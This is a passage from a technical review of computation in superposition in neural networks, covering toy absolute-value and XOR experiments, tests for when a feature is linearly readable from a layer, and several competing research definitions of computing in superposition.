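A later experiment avoided the problem of comparing losses by varying the number of neurons while keeping the data the same. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute six absolute values with 12, 10, 8 or 6 neurons. Each feature was active 1 percent of the time and was 0.9 times as important as the one before, so all six mattered. They added a bias to the hidden layer and again kept the best of 1,000 networks for each width.

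They then tested all 729 combinations of the values −1, 0 and 1. The network with 12 neurons made no errors, but the narrower ones did, and their losses grew with the number of active features. The paper gives the training range as 0 to 1, but this is probably a slip, because training on that range would not have taught the network to handle negative inputs correctly.

Hamblin and colleagues also measured how strongly each input excited and inhibited each output through the hidden layer. With 12 neurons, an input excited its own output and had no effect on the others. With fewer neurons, an input excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and excitation exceeded inhibition only at its own output. The cancellation that Elhage and colleagues had traced in a few neurons was therefore widespread in these networks.

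They found much the same with another nonlinear function, exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two neurons can compute it:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1).

The first neuron responds when at least one input is present, and the second cancels its response when both are. For six XORs, 12 neurons again gave exact answers, and narrower networks made errors that grew with the number of active features. The XOR circuit needs inhibition even when no neurons are shared, so inhibition alone is not a sign of superposition. Researchers can tell the two kinds of inhibition apart in a toy network because they know the correct circuit, which they usually don't for a real image classifier.

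These experiments are good evidence that functions can share neurons that each would otherwise need for itself. They are weaker evidence that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, because even the narrowest network had six neurons for six outputs.

### Limits of the absolute-value experiment

The 2022 experiment had far more outputs than neurons, but other aspects of its design made the task easier. Every input feature had its own coordinate, so a neuron could respond to one feature and ignore the other 99 by giving them weights of zero. Every output feature also had its own coordinate, with its own ReLU to remove negative errors. Features had to share neurons only in the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks can compute "even on data that is represented in superposition", but the inputs in this experiment were not in superposition. Whether the result counts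 as computation in superposition depends on the definition, since some later definitions require superposed inputs or outputs. Shi and colleagues point out that a general account would have to explain whether outputs can stay compressed and serve as inputs to further layers, which a network with one hidden layer cannot show.

Importance also declines steeply. With a factor of 0.8, the first 20 features carry 98.8 percent of the total importance, and the hundredth is about four billion times less important than the first. A network that used its 40 neurons for exact circuits for the first 20 features would have 98.8 percent less weighted error than one that always guessed the average. Sharing neurons among more features could remove at most the remaining 1.2 percent, however sparse the data. The experiment shows that training finds shared solutions, but "100 features in 40 neurons" should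 not be read as 100 accurate absolute values.

The experiment also measured success by average loss. In the sparsest setting, nearly all nonempty inputs had one active feature, so a network could achieve a low loss while failing on most combinations of two or more. Hamblin and colleagues found that their narrower networks did worse as more features became active, which suggests that such failures are typical. The absolute-value experiment doesn't provide a guarantee like those discussed earlier for storage, which cover every combination of up to k features.

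Elhage and colleagues did not derive a rule for how the number of neurons needed grows with the total number of features or with how many features are active at once. Their sweep used one number of features and one number of neurons, and they explain in a footnote that they chose these to make the effect easy to see in a plot. The network learned the task more easily with more neurons, but they kept the number small.

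The task is also limited because each absolute value depends on a single input. The network never has to combine two features, as it would to compute "car" from "wheel" and "window". It only has to handle positive and negative values of each input separately and add the results. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether the task is "representative of computation in superposition generally, or idiosyncratic". They also asked which kinds of computation can share neurons, and whether each output must depend on only a few inputs.

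In a follow-up two months later, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested absolute values on superposed inputs. They sent 512 features through a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions and trained networks to recover each feature's absolute value from the result. About 16 features were active on a typical input. Every neuron now received a mixture of features, and no choice of weights could completely isolate one of them.

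However, these networks had 2,048 neurons, four for every feature. With so many available, networks reached a lower loss when more of their neurons served only one feature each. But when the task was only to recover the features, networks with mostly dedicated neurons did as well as networks with mostly shared ones.

The more dedicated networks also had more negative biases. Jermyn and colleagues explained these biases only for the recovery task, where a negative bias keeps a neuron silent when its input is weak enough to be interference from other features. The same filtering would be useful before taking an absolute value, since a neuron that responds to interference passes it on as if it were a real feature. This experiment had superposed inputs but plenty of neurons. A narrow layer deep inside a network may have both superposed inputs and few neurons, a shortage that the 2022 experiment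 with 40 neurons tested only with clean inputs.

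## When a feature counts as readable from a layer

Each output in the absolute-value experiment had its own coordinate, so the researchers could compare it directly with its target. A layer that computes more features than it has neurons cannot give every feature its own coordinate, so a claim that it has computed a particular feature depends on a rule for reading that feature from the whole layer. The rule has to restrict the decoder, because a sufficiently powerful decoder could compute the XOR of two inputs from the inputs themselves, and its success would not show that the layer had computed anything. The usual tests therefore allow little more than a weighted sum.

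### Three definitions

Hänni and colleagues compare three tests for features that are either 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Let h(x) be the layer's activation vector on input x. The reading of feature i is

rᵢ(x) = vᵢ · h(x) + cᵢ,

where the vector vᵢ and the constant cᵢ are the same for every input in a set X. The tests are:

- Weak linear representation, or linear separability: rᵢ(x) < rᵢ(x′) whenever feature i is absent from x and present in x′.
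- ε-linear representation: |rᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| < ε for every feature i and every input x in X.
- ReLU-linear representation: the average over X of ‖f(x) − ReLU(r(x))‖ is less than ε, where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector of errors on all m features.

A feature is separable if a flat boundary, or hyperplane, divides the inputs that have it from those that don't, even if some inputs lie very close to the boundary. ε-linear representation also requires the readings to cluster tightly around 0 and 1. ReLU-linear representation, the test implicit in the 2022 toy models, limits only the average error.

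For a single feature, separability and ε-linear representation lie on one scale. Suppose the readings for absent and present inputs fill two ranges that are a distance g apart, and the wider range has width w. Shifting and rescaling the readings can reduce the largest error to

w / (2(w + g)).

Any gap above zero therefore allows an error below ½, but an error of 0.1 requires a gap at least four times as wide as the wider range. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, with at most two features active, the dot product for feature 1 runs from −1 to 0 when the feature is absent and from 0.5 to 1 when it is present. The feature is separable, but the best linear readout still has an error of ⅓ on some inputs.

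Two simple cases show how much the tests can disagree. In the first, the layer holds only two binary inputs, a and b, which occur in every combination, and the feature to read is their AND. The second is the layer described earlier, which stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, each present 1 percent of the time.

| Test | AND of a and b, read from a and b themselves | Two features stored as f₁ − f₂ |
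|---|---|---|
| Weak linear representation | Passes: a + b exceeds 1.5 only when both are present | Fails: h is 0 when both are present and when neither is |
| ε-linear representation | Error of at least ¼ | Error of at least ½ |
| ReLU-linear representation | Passes with no error, as ReLU(a + b − 1) | Passes with an average error of 0.00014 |

In the middle column, nothing has processed a and b, yet their AND already passes two of the tests because the threshold or ReLU at the end of the readout supplies the nonlinearity. Passing those tests therefore does not show that the network computed the AND before the readout. A weighted sum alone cannot compute it, because for any weights its readings for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as its readings for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas the correct totals are 1 and 0. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one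 is ¼ or more. If a weighted sum can read the AND of two such inputs from a layer with a uniform error below ¼, the network must have applied a nonlinearity before the readout.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the readout does the computation. A layer stores m features, and a separate threshold unit for each pair of features reads their AND directly from the layer.

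### Uniform small error lets layers be chained

Suppose two readings r₁ and r₂ are always within 0.1 of the true values, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1). When both features are present, r₁ + r₂ is between 1.8 and 2.2, so the neuron outputs 0.8 to 1.2. When only one is present, the sum is at most 1.2 and the output at most 0.2. When neither is present, the output is 0. In general, if each reading is within ε of its true value, the neuron computes the AND of the two features to within 2ε.

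Hänni and colleagues state this as a theorem: if two features have ε-linear representations, two neurons are enough to give their AND and OR ε′-linear representations, for some larger error ε′. In their proof sketch, each neuron passes on one reading. A weighted sum of those two neurons has an error of at least ¼ even when the readings are exact, for the reason given above. A better choice of neurons keeps both errors within 2ε:

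AND ≈ ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1),

OR ≈ ReLU(r₁ + r₂) − ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1).

The error still doubles at each step. If every AND feeds another AND in the next layer, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8, which is too large to tell present from absent. Extra neurons prevent this growth. The smaller of the two readings is always within ε of the AND, and three neurons compute it:

min(r₁, r₂) = ReLU(r₁) − ReLU(−r₁) − ReLU(r₁ − r₂).

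This solves a problem that Hänni and colleagues leave to the reader, of computing an AND without adding error. When ε is below ¼, two neurons can even remove the error. For readings within 0.1,

(ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1.2) − ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1.8)) / 0.6

is exactly 1 when both features are present and exactly 0 otherwise. A layer with fewer neurons than features cannot afford two or three neurons for each AND. In their deep networks, Hänni and colleagues instead follow each computing layer with a correction layer, whose neurons reduce the errors of many features together.

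Small uniform error guarantees that an AND neuron will work, but it isn't necessary. With three directions at 120 degrees and at most two active features, the best readings have errors of up to ⅓. Even so, ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) equals ⅓ when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 on every other input, so tripling it gives the exact AND. A layer could therefore fail a strict ε-linear test and still supply usable inputs to the next layer.

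### Separability is what probes measure

Researchers usually look for a feature with a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), cited by Garg and colleagues, found that such probes extracted features like the presence of cats or dogs increasingly well from deeper layers of vision models. Later studies used probes to find sentiment and the state of a game. A probe only has to put inputs on the correct side of a boundary, so it tests whether the feature is separable, and in practice only on a sample of inputs. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the feature, since Hänni and colleagues prove that ANDs are readable even from layers with random weights.

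Separability has the advantage of tolerating changes in scale. Many language models rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before a layer reads it. Vompa points out that this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the factor depends on the input. A sum of k nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 has a length of about √k, so after rescaling, a feature's reading is about four times as large when it is active alone as when it is one of 16 active features. A threshold can still separate present from absent if interference is small. However, if the fixed length is 1, the readings for a present feature range from about 0.25 to 1, so the largest error along that direction is at least 0.375.

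The disadvantage is that separability sets no minimum margin between the readings for present and absent features. Suppose a reading lies between −1 and 0 when its feature is absent and between 0.01 and 1 when it is present. The readings r₁ and r₂ of two weakly present features can then sum to 0.02, while one strongly present feature on its own can bring the sum to 1, so no threshold on r₁ + r₂ detects the AND of the two features.

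In Theorem 9, Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for some pairs of separable features, no further layer of any width makes the AND or the OR separable. Their example is a square of points (x₁, x₂) with coordinates between −1 and 1, where feature 1 is present if x₁ > 0 and feature 2 if x₂ > 0. The point (0.001, 1) has both features, while (0, 1) has only feature 2. Points with and without the AND can be arbitrarily close, so a readout that moved from near 0 to near 1 between them would need an unlimited slope, but a ReLU layer has a maximum slope.

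This argument rules out a uniform error below ½, but it doesn't rule out separability, which requires no jump. The AND is separable in this example, since min(x₁, x₂) is positive exactly when both features are present, and three neurons compute it. The theorem becomes true if feature 2 instead counts as present when x₂ ≥ 0. Any continuous reading that separates the AND must then have the same value everywhere on the border between inputs with the AND and inputs without it. That border includes (0.5, 0), which has the AND, and (0, 0.5), which lacks it. Since these two inputs have the same reading, the AND is not separable. The proof uses only continuity, so adding more layers would not make the AND separable.

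The argument about slope applies to real networks, even though exact ties on a border are artificial. If an input where the AND is true can be as close as δ to one where it is false, a reading with error at most ε must have a slope of at least (1 − 2ε)/δ somewhere. For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the slope must reach at least 800, so interference of 0.001 can shift the reading by 0.8.

### Average error is what training reduces

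Training reduces a network's average loss on the inputs it receives, so ReLU-linear representation is the closest of the three tests to what training optimizes. It also places no requirements on combinations of features that never occur. A small average error still implies that most readings are good. If the average is below ε, some reading is wrong by ½ or more on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs.

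For rare features, however, that fraction can include every input on which the feature is present. If a feature is present on one input in a thousand, a readout that always returns 0 has an average error of only 0.001. Reading the AND from the layer that stores f₁ − f₂ has the same problem. The readout fails on only one input in 10,000, but those are exactly the inputs on which the AND equals 1, and no later layer can distinguish them from inputs with neither feature.

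The ReLU in the test also hides errors that would affect later neurons. A reading of −5 for an absent feature passes the test just as 0 does. But a neuron that detects whether at least two of three features are present, ReLU(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − 1), would then output 0 even when the other two features are present. The network could remove negative readings first, but as Hänni and colleagues note, this takes one ReLU for each of the m features, and a layer in superposition has fewer than m neurons.

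Experiments suggest that the choice of average matters too. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks on one toy task and calculated how many features could be active before at least one feature stopped being separable. With squared error as the loss, the worst feature was separable only when no more than one feature was active. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, every feature remained separable with about 4 active features in networks of width 50 and about 10 in networks of width 400. The measure depends only on the worst feature, so a network that represents a few features poorly scores badly even if the rest are easy to read.

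### Thresholds and the limit on linear readouts

If every reading is less than ½ away from its true value of 0 or 1, a threshold at ½ recovers the values exactly, as Shi and colleagues point out. This is called thresholded recovery. It requires little more than separability, because any feature with a gap between its absent and present readings can have an error below ½ after rescaling. A network can apply the threshold with two neurons per feature: for readings within ε,

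(ReLU(r − ε) − ReLU(r − 1 + ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

is exactly 0 or 1.

Without a threshold, a linear readout of more features than dimensions always has some error. Borobia and colleagues use a classical argument to show how much. Let Mᵢⱼ be the response of readout i to feature j, and scale each readout so that it responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The average of Mᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different features is then at least

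(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

Each of the m diagonal entries of M is 1, so the entries add up to m, and so do their squares. Because every reading passes through d dimensions, M has rank at most d. The squared entries of such a matrix add up to at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by d, which here is m²/d. The squares of the other m(m − 1) entries therefore add up to at least m²/d − m, and dividing by m(m − 1) gives the bound.

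When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/d, so at least one feature interferes with another by about 1/√d or more, even when only one feature is active. Three directions at 120 degrees meet the bound exactly, because it equals ¼ and every overlap has size ½. The scaling is essential because multiplying a readout by 0.1 would reduce its interference tenfold but shrink the signal just as much. For ε-linear representation, ε/(1 − ε) must be at least the square root of the bound. With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, ε must be at least 0.09, so the readings within 0.1 in the AND example would be barely possible. With a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.01.

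The errors grow with the number of active features. When a random set of k features is active and m is much larger than both k and d, every linear readout scaled in this way has a typical error of at least about √(k/d). A threshold at ½ can still recover the active features exactly. Borobia and colleagues prove that, for d² random directions and large d, it almost always identifies a random set of up to about d/log d active features, similar to the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for the toy-model decoder. For example, with a million features in 10,000 dimensions and 25 active, the typical error is about 0.05, and a reading would have to be wrong by ten times that amount to cross the threshold. The limit on linear readouts therefore matters mainly when a later step needs accurate values, because a threshold removes the error if the step depends only on which features are present.

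For random inputs, "almost always" also needs a precise meaning, because Li and colleagues show that making the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability.

A layer can have low average interference and still have no readable features. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 200 features, two along each of 100 orthogonal directions. Each feature interferes completely with its partner and not at all with the others, so the average squared interference is 1/199, the lowest possible value. But no decoder can distinguish the two features in a pair. Random directions also come very close to this minimum, so a near-minimum average is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement.

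Borobia and colleagues compared random directions with 40 sets of directions from published models. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, supplied 24 of the sets, and a language model's own weights supplied the other 16. In all 40 sets, the best linear readout had more interference than with the same number of random directions in the same dimension. Some feature also provably stopped being separable with 4 to 40 fewer features active than for random directions. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of one model came much closer to the minimum interference than those trained on the model itself, so the extra interference probably reflects what the model had learned. These are worst-case results about estimated directions, and they do not show how often a linear readout fails on real text.

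### Graded and non-linear features

All three definitions assume features that are 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may also have multi-valued or continuous features. The ε-linear test extends directly to these, as in the width bounds of Garg and colleagues, but separability does not, because a feature present at a strength near 0 is almost the same as an absent one. Borobia and colleagues therefore assume a minimum strength for active features. Vompa's matching condition is that the threshold must be above the largest interference on absent features and below the weakest true value minus the largest interference on present ones. If the weakest value is 0.4 and interference never exceeds 0.15, any threshold between 0.15 and 0.25 works.

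Such a threshold recovers only whether the feature is present, not its strength, so the limit on linear readouts is more serious for graded features.

Some features, such as the quantities mentioned earlier that vary along curves, may not have linear readings. If a layer stored the day of the year as a point on a circle, a linear threshold could separate summer from winter, but no weighted sum of the two coordinates would give the day's number. The layer would fail an ε-linear test for the date even if later layers could use the date. Hänni and colleagues accept that a fuller understanding of networks might require their definition to allow certain non-linear features. However, a more permissive readout makes it harder to tell whether the layer or the readout computed the feature.

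## Competing definitions of computing in superposition

A readability test shows whether one feature is available after a layer, but not how many features the layer must produce to count as computing in superposition, or whether its inputs and outputs must also be in superposition. Researchers have proposed at least six definitions since 2022, and a network can meet one while failing another.

### From simulation to counting

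Elhage and colleagues consider a small network to be computing in superposition when it noisily simulates a larger, sparser one that has no interference. This definition is attractive for interpretability because a researcher who knew every feature could convert the small network's activations into those of the large one, where each feature has its own neuron.

On this view, a network computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the larger network it simulates. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so the larger network for 100 absolute values has 200. A network that approximated all 100 with 150 neurons would be simulating it, even with more neurons than functions. So would the networks of Hamblin and colleagues, which approximated six absolute values with six to ten neurons instead of 12. Elhage and colleagues set no limit on the noise, so it is unclear how inaccurate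 a simulation can be and still count.

Gurnee and colleagues call superposition "representational" when it occurs in a language model's residual stream, which stores more features than it has dimensions. They call it "computational" when the model's neurons extract more features from their input than there are neurons.

Their motivating example is recognizing phrases. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, so "social security" becomes two tokens that together mean something neither means alone. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that responded to 21 such phrases but not to other pairs containing only one of the two words. They found many, but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to a variety of unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activation of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every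 other token combination observed. These neurons perform a computation because they produce a new feature, the AND of a token and the token before it.

Showing that a whole layer meets this definition would require counting the features it extracts, and the count depends on what qualifies as a separate feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". Three dedicated neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", would let a probe detect this feature accurately, although none of the three is in superposition. If every such combination counted, a few dedicated neurons would seem to extract many features. The ε-linear test with a small ε excludes such combinations.

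The most recent definition of this kind directly compares the number of functions with the number of neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, ask whether a network with sparse inputs can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, use nearly the same wording. Both papers study a task from Braun and colleagues (2025), in which 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues wanted a small example of computation in superposition that arises through training, since most existing examples were designed by hand.

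Any network approximates 100 functions to some degree, so this definition needs a standard of accuracy. Bhagat and colleagues use the loss of a network that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the other 50. An active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Half the time it is negative and its ReLU is 0, so ignoring it adds no error. When it is positive, the squared error averages ⅓. An ignored function therefore has an average squared error of ⅙ when its input is active, and the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. A network that shares its neurons usefully should do better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also check that the error is similar for all 100 functions. Fifty neurons can keep the error similarly low on all of them only by sharing.

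A definition that only counts nonlinear functions is too easy to satisfy. Suppose three neurons hold a, b and a AND b, where a and b are 0 or 1. Weighted sums of the three, plus a constant, give all ten nonlinear Boolean functions of a and b. For example, a OR b is a + b − (a AND b), and a XOR b is a + b − 2(a AND b). Three neurons therefore give ten functions exactly, with no sparsity or interference. The count is informative only if the functions are not weighted sums of a smaller set. The tasks in use meet this condition, because no AND of two features is a weighted sum of the ANDs of other pairs, and no ReLU of one input is a weighted sum of the ReLUs of other inputs.

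### Layers that feed other layers

A definition based on one hidden layer leaves open whether another layer could use the results. Hänni and colleagues wanted a model in which superposition helps with the task itself, not just with moving information through a bottleneck. They object that the 2022 toy models involve "almost no computation" and that the squaring networks of Scherlis and colleagues keep part of the computation out of superposition.

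One definition centers on a task called universal AND. A single layer receives m Boolean features, of which at most k are active, and must make the AND of every pair readable. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair. The layer computes in superposition if it uses far fewer neurons and still gives every AND an ε-linear representation, with the results stored as overlapping directions. In the basic version of the task each input feature has its own coordinate, while in the stronger version the input features overlap too.

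In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) similarly criticize the 2022 storage model for showing how to compress variables and read them out again but not how to compute with them while they are compressed. They extend computation in superposition from logic gates to small networks, many of which share one large network. How many fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. The post now includes a correction to some of its mathematics, but Bushnaq and Mendel believe the main conclusions still largely hold.

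Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, impose the strictest requirements. Their short definition is that a network computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons (n) than input features (m). But they study layers whose inputs and outputs are also in superposition, so that m inputs and m′ outputs must each fit into n dimensions, because a layer deep inside a network receives its features from a similar layer and passes its results to another. They also require exact Boolean results so that errors do not build up from layer to layer.

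Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, suggest a way to apply this idea to one layer at a time. They treat a layer's weight matrix W as a product of two matrices:

W = CD.

D decodes the previous layer's activations into a list with one entry per feature. C then connects each feature to the neurons that use it. For example, to compute x₃ AND x₆, it might connect both features to neurons 4 and 10, each of which computes that AND. Other ANDs use different but overlapping sets of neurons. This list exists only in the analysis, but its length is the number of features, which can be compared with the number of neurons. The equation leaves out biases and nonlinearities, so it describes how features pass between layers but not how the ReLU combines them.

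### One stored vector and many gates

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as computing in superposition when it computes many decisions from one vector that stores more features than it has dimensions. Each decision is a threshold gate with its own unit, so computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 units. The goal is to minimize the width of the stored vector.

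This suits a different question, which is how much a layer must store so that the next layer can compute any of a large family of functions. It also requires deciding what counts as success, because several gates can use the same reading of a feature. If interference badly distorts that reading, every gate that uses it may fail. Suppose this happens on one input in 1,000 and makes 2,000 gates give wrong outputs. The average number of wrong outputs per input is then two, although the network gets everything right on 99.9 percent of inputs. The required width can therefore differ between Li and colleagues' two standards, a small expected number of errors and a high probability of none.

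### The definitions side by side

The table treats the two versions of universal AND separately. "Functions" means the new features that the network has to compute.

| Definition | Must inputs be superposed? | Fewer neurons than functions? | Must outputs stay superposed? | Error allowed | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | No | Fewer than the simulated network has | No | Average loss, with no fixed limit | Neurons in the simulated network |
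| Gurnee and colleagues | Not specified | Yes | Yes, in the neurons | Not specified | Features that the neurons extract |
| Hänni and colleagues, basic version | No | Yes | Yes | Less than ε on every sufficiently sparse input | Boolean functions per layer |
| Hänni and colleagues, stronger version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less than ε on every sufficiently sparse input | Boolean functions per layer |
| Adler and Shavit | Yes | Fewer neurons than input features | Yes | None in their constructions | Neurons and parameters |
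| Bhagat and colleagues; Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | No | Yes | No | Loss below that of a network without sharing | Nonlinear functions and nonlinearities |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No, one unit per gate | No | Few expected errors, or probably none | Dimensions of the stored vector |

Adler and Shavit do allow errors when they prove lower bounds, which makes those bounds stronger.

Borobia and colleagues see the debate about trained toy models as a question of decoding, specifically which kind of readout the trained network supports. This view explains much of the disagreement about error. But researchers who agreed on a readout would still have to decide whether clean inputs are acceptable and whether output units count as neurons.

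### Three networks, different verdicts

Three networks show where these choices matter. The first is the 2022 absolute-value network, with 100 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 100 outputs. The second is a universal-AND layer, where each input has its own coordinate and the ANDs of pairs of inputs remain in fewer neurons than there are pairs. The third is a storage bottleneck, where d dimensions hold m features and a separate ReLU reads out each feature.

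| Definition | Absolute-value network | Universal AND with clean inputs | Storage bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, storage only |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, representational only |
| Hänni and colleagues, basic version | Not shown | Yes | No |
| Hänni and colleagues, stronger version | No | No | No |
| Adler and Shavit | No | No | No |
| Bhagat and colleagues; Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Yes, if only hidden neurons count | Yes | No |
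| Li and colleagues | Outside its scope | No | Yes, for Boolean features |

The definitions differ most on whether the absolute-value network computes in superposition. It has graded features and a low average loss, whereas Hänni and colleagues require Boolean features and a small error on every input. It also has a ReLU at each output. If those ReLUs count as nonlinearities, the network has 140 nonlinearities for 100 functions and doesn't meet the definition that Bhagat and colleagues use. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained doesn't have this problem because its output layer is linear, so its 50 hidden neurons are its only nonlinearities.

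The universal-AND layer satisfies every definition that accepts clean inputs. It even satisfies Adler and Shavit's short definition, since it can have fewer neurons than inputs. It fails only their further requirement that the inputs fit into as many dimensions as there are neurons.

Five of the six definitions exclude the storage bottleneck, though their wording alone does not always exclude it. Elhage and colleagues also describe storage as simulating a larger network, so in their account only the task distinguishes storage from computation. Li and colleagues allow gates with any fixed number of inputs and do not rule out gates with one input. Such a gate could output 1 exactly when feature i is present, which only requires recovering that feature. The storage bottleneck is therefore the simplest case of their definition when features are 0 or 1, although they discuss feature recovery separately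 from gates that combine features.

### Whether the inputs must be superposed

Adler and Shavit credit Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with introducing the problem of computing many ANDs in superposition, but criticize their model for putting only the neurons in superposition. They say the model avoids some of the main difficulties by giving each input and output its own coordinate, and that it works for only one layer because its errors would accumulate.

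They also note that the first model uses fewer neurons than their lower bound seems to allow. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the number of parameters. A layer of n neurons between m separate inputs and m′ separate outputs has n(m + m′) weights. If the inputs and outputs must also fit into n dimensions, a layer has only n² weights. Giving each input and output its own coordinate can therefore add many parameters without adding neurons, so we can infer little about one kind of layer from a result about the other.

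Hänni and colleagues, including all three researchers who proposed the first model, answered much of this criticism in work that Adler and Shavit describe as concurrent with their own. They proved a version of universal AND for superposed inputs and added layers that reduce the error, so that a deep network can carry out many steps. The criticism about outputs is also weaker for their basic theorem. The inputs in that theorem have separate coordinates, but the network ends at its ReLU neurons, where the ANDs can be read as overlapping directions.

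The best argument for requiring superposed inputs is that networks chain layers. If a layer produces more features than it has neurons, the next layer necessarily receives them in superposition, so a definition that assumes clean inputs can describe only the first step of such a computation.

An experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which could be read as evidence for the other side, doesn't test inputs that outnumber the available dimensions. They trained their network with each input on its own coordinate and again with the inputs embedded as random directions, and found the same solution. This shows that inputs don't need to line up with coordinates. But the embedding placed 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, where random directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can recover every feature exactly.

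Clean inputs have the advantage in experiments that any interference must come from the layer under study, but the design of the task still matters. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, argues that toy models with a hidden layer narrower than their input make it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation, the packing of many computations into few neurons. Features in such a model have to share neurons just to get through the layer, whatever function it computes. Universal AND can avoid this. For example, 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can pass on every input separately but can't give each pair its own neuron. Any need to share neurons then comes from computing the ANDs.

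Assuming clean inputs is enough to support a claim that neurons can share nonlinear work, but not a claim about the middle of a deep network. The stronger version of Hänni and colleagues' definition, or Adler and Shavit's definition, is more appropriate there.

### Whether removing interference is computation

The readout of the storage bottleneck is a nonlinear function of the layer's activations, but it is meant to leave the features unchanged. It therefore counts as computation if a definition requires only a nonlinear function of the activations, but not if the definition requires the features to change.

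Most of the definitions describe computation as functions of features, so they do not count removing interference as computation. Elhage and colleagues imagine a larger network, free of interference, that the real network simulates. They treat removing interference as part of making the simulation accurate, since nothing in the larger network corresponds to it. Bhagat and colleagues would not count it as computation either, because returning a feature unchanged is a linear function. Under Gurnee and colleagues' definition, neurons that only clean up existing features extract nothing new. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the cleanup part of representation. They speak of superposition only when a bias and a ReLU recover the correct set of active features, so their test of whether a layer stores the features includes the nonlinear readout.

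The line between storage and computation is therefore fine, and can depend on the data. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's task, the target is ReLU(x), which differs from x only when x is negative. If all the inputs were positive, the network would only have to reproduce them, which is storage. They also compare their network with one by Gibson, which receives graded inputs and must output a fixed value for each active one, whatever its strength. They regard this as computation in superposition, but if the inputs were only 0 or 1, the same task would amount to recovering the features.

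Adler and Shavit's work gives a reason to take seriously the number of neurons such tasks require. In their Neural Permutation problem, a network must reorder m Boolean features, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. If every feature had its own coordinate, this would need no nonlinearity. In superposition, a linear map can read each feature along its old direction and write it along its new one, but it also carries over the interference. Adler and Shavit prove that permutations require at least as many neurons, up to a constant factor, as their lower bound for pairwise ANDs.

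The proof relies on the fact that m features have m! possible orders, so a network design that can produce all of them needs enough parameters to specify which one. It doesn't show that removing interference in itself takes many parameters. A single order can require far fewer. For example, leaving every feature in place is a permutation that requires no work. The result does show that moving superposed features around can be as demanding as combining them, which a definition that counts only nonlinear functions of features doesn't capture.

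A better criterion is whether a layer has fewer neurons than features. The storage bottleneck removes interference with one ReLU for each feature, so its features share dimensions but not nonlinearities. The correction layers of Hänni and colleagues are also meant only to return the features they receive, but they have fewer neurons than features, so the features share the neurons that do the nonlinear work. This can reasonably be called computation in superposition if the definition includes nonlinear functions of the activations and not only of the features. The storage bottleneck would still not qualify, because its features do not share neurons.

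## Why a nonlinear function of superposed inputs is harder than storage

A storage bottleneck can give each feature its own ReLU. But a layer that computes in superposition has fewer nonlinearities than functions, so it must apply them while several features are still mixed together, which changes the effect of interference.

### How interference gets into a computation

In storage, interference is added only once, and a threshold at the end removes it as long as every reading of a 0-or-1 feature is off by less than ½.

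Linear operations keep things this simple. If a linear map L acts on a stored vector, then

L(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂) = f₁L(w₁) + f₂L(w₂),

so each feature contributes what it would have contributed alone. A ReLU doesn't have this property, because ReLU(a + b) generally differs from ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Suppose feature 1 adds a = 1 to a neuron's input and feature 2 adds b = −1. Separately they would produce outputs of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Together they produce 0, the same output as when neither feature is active.

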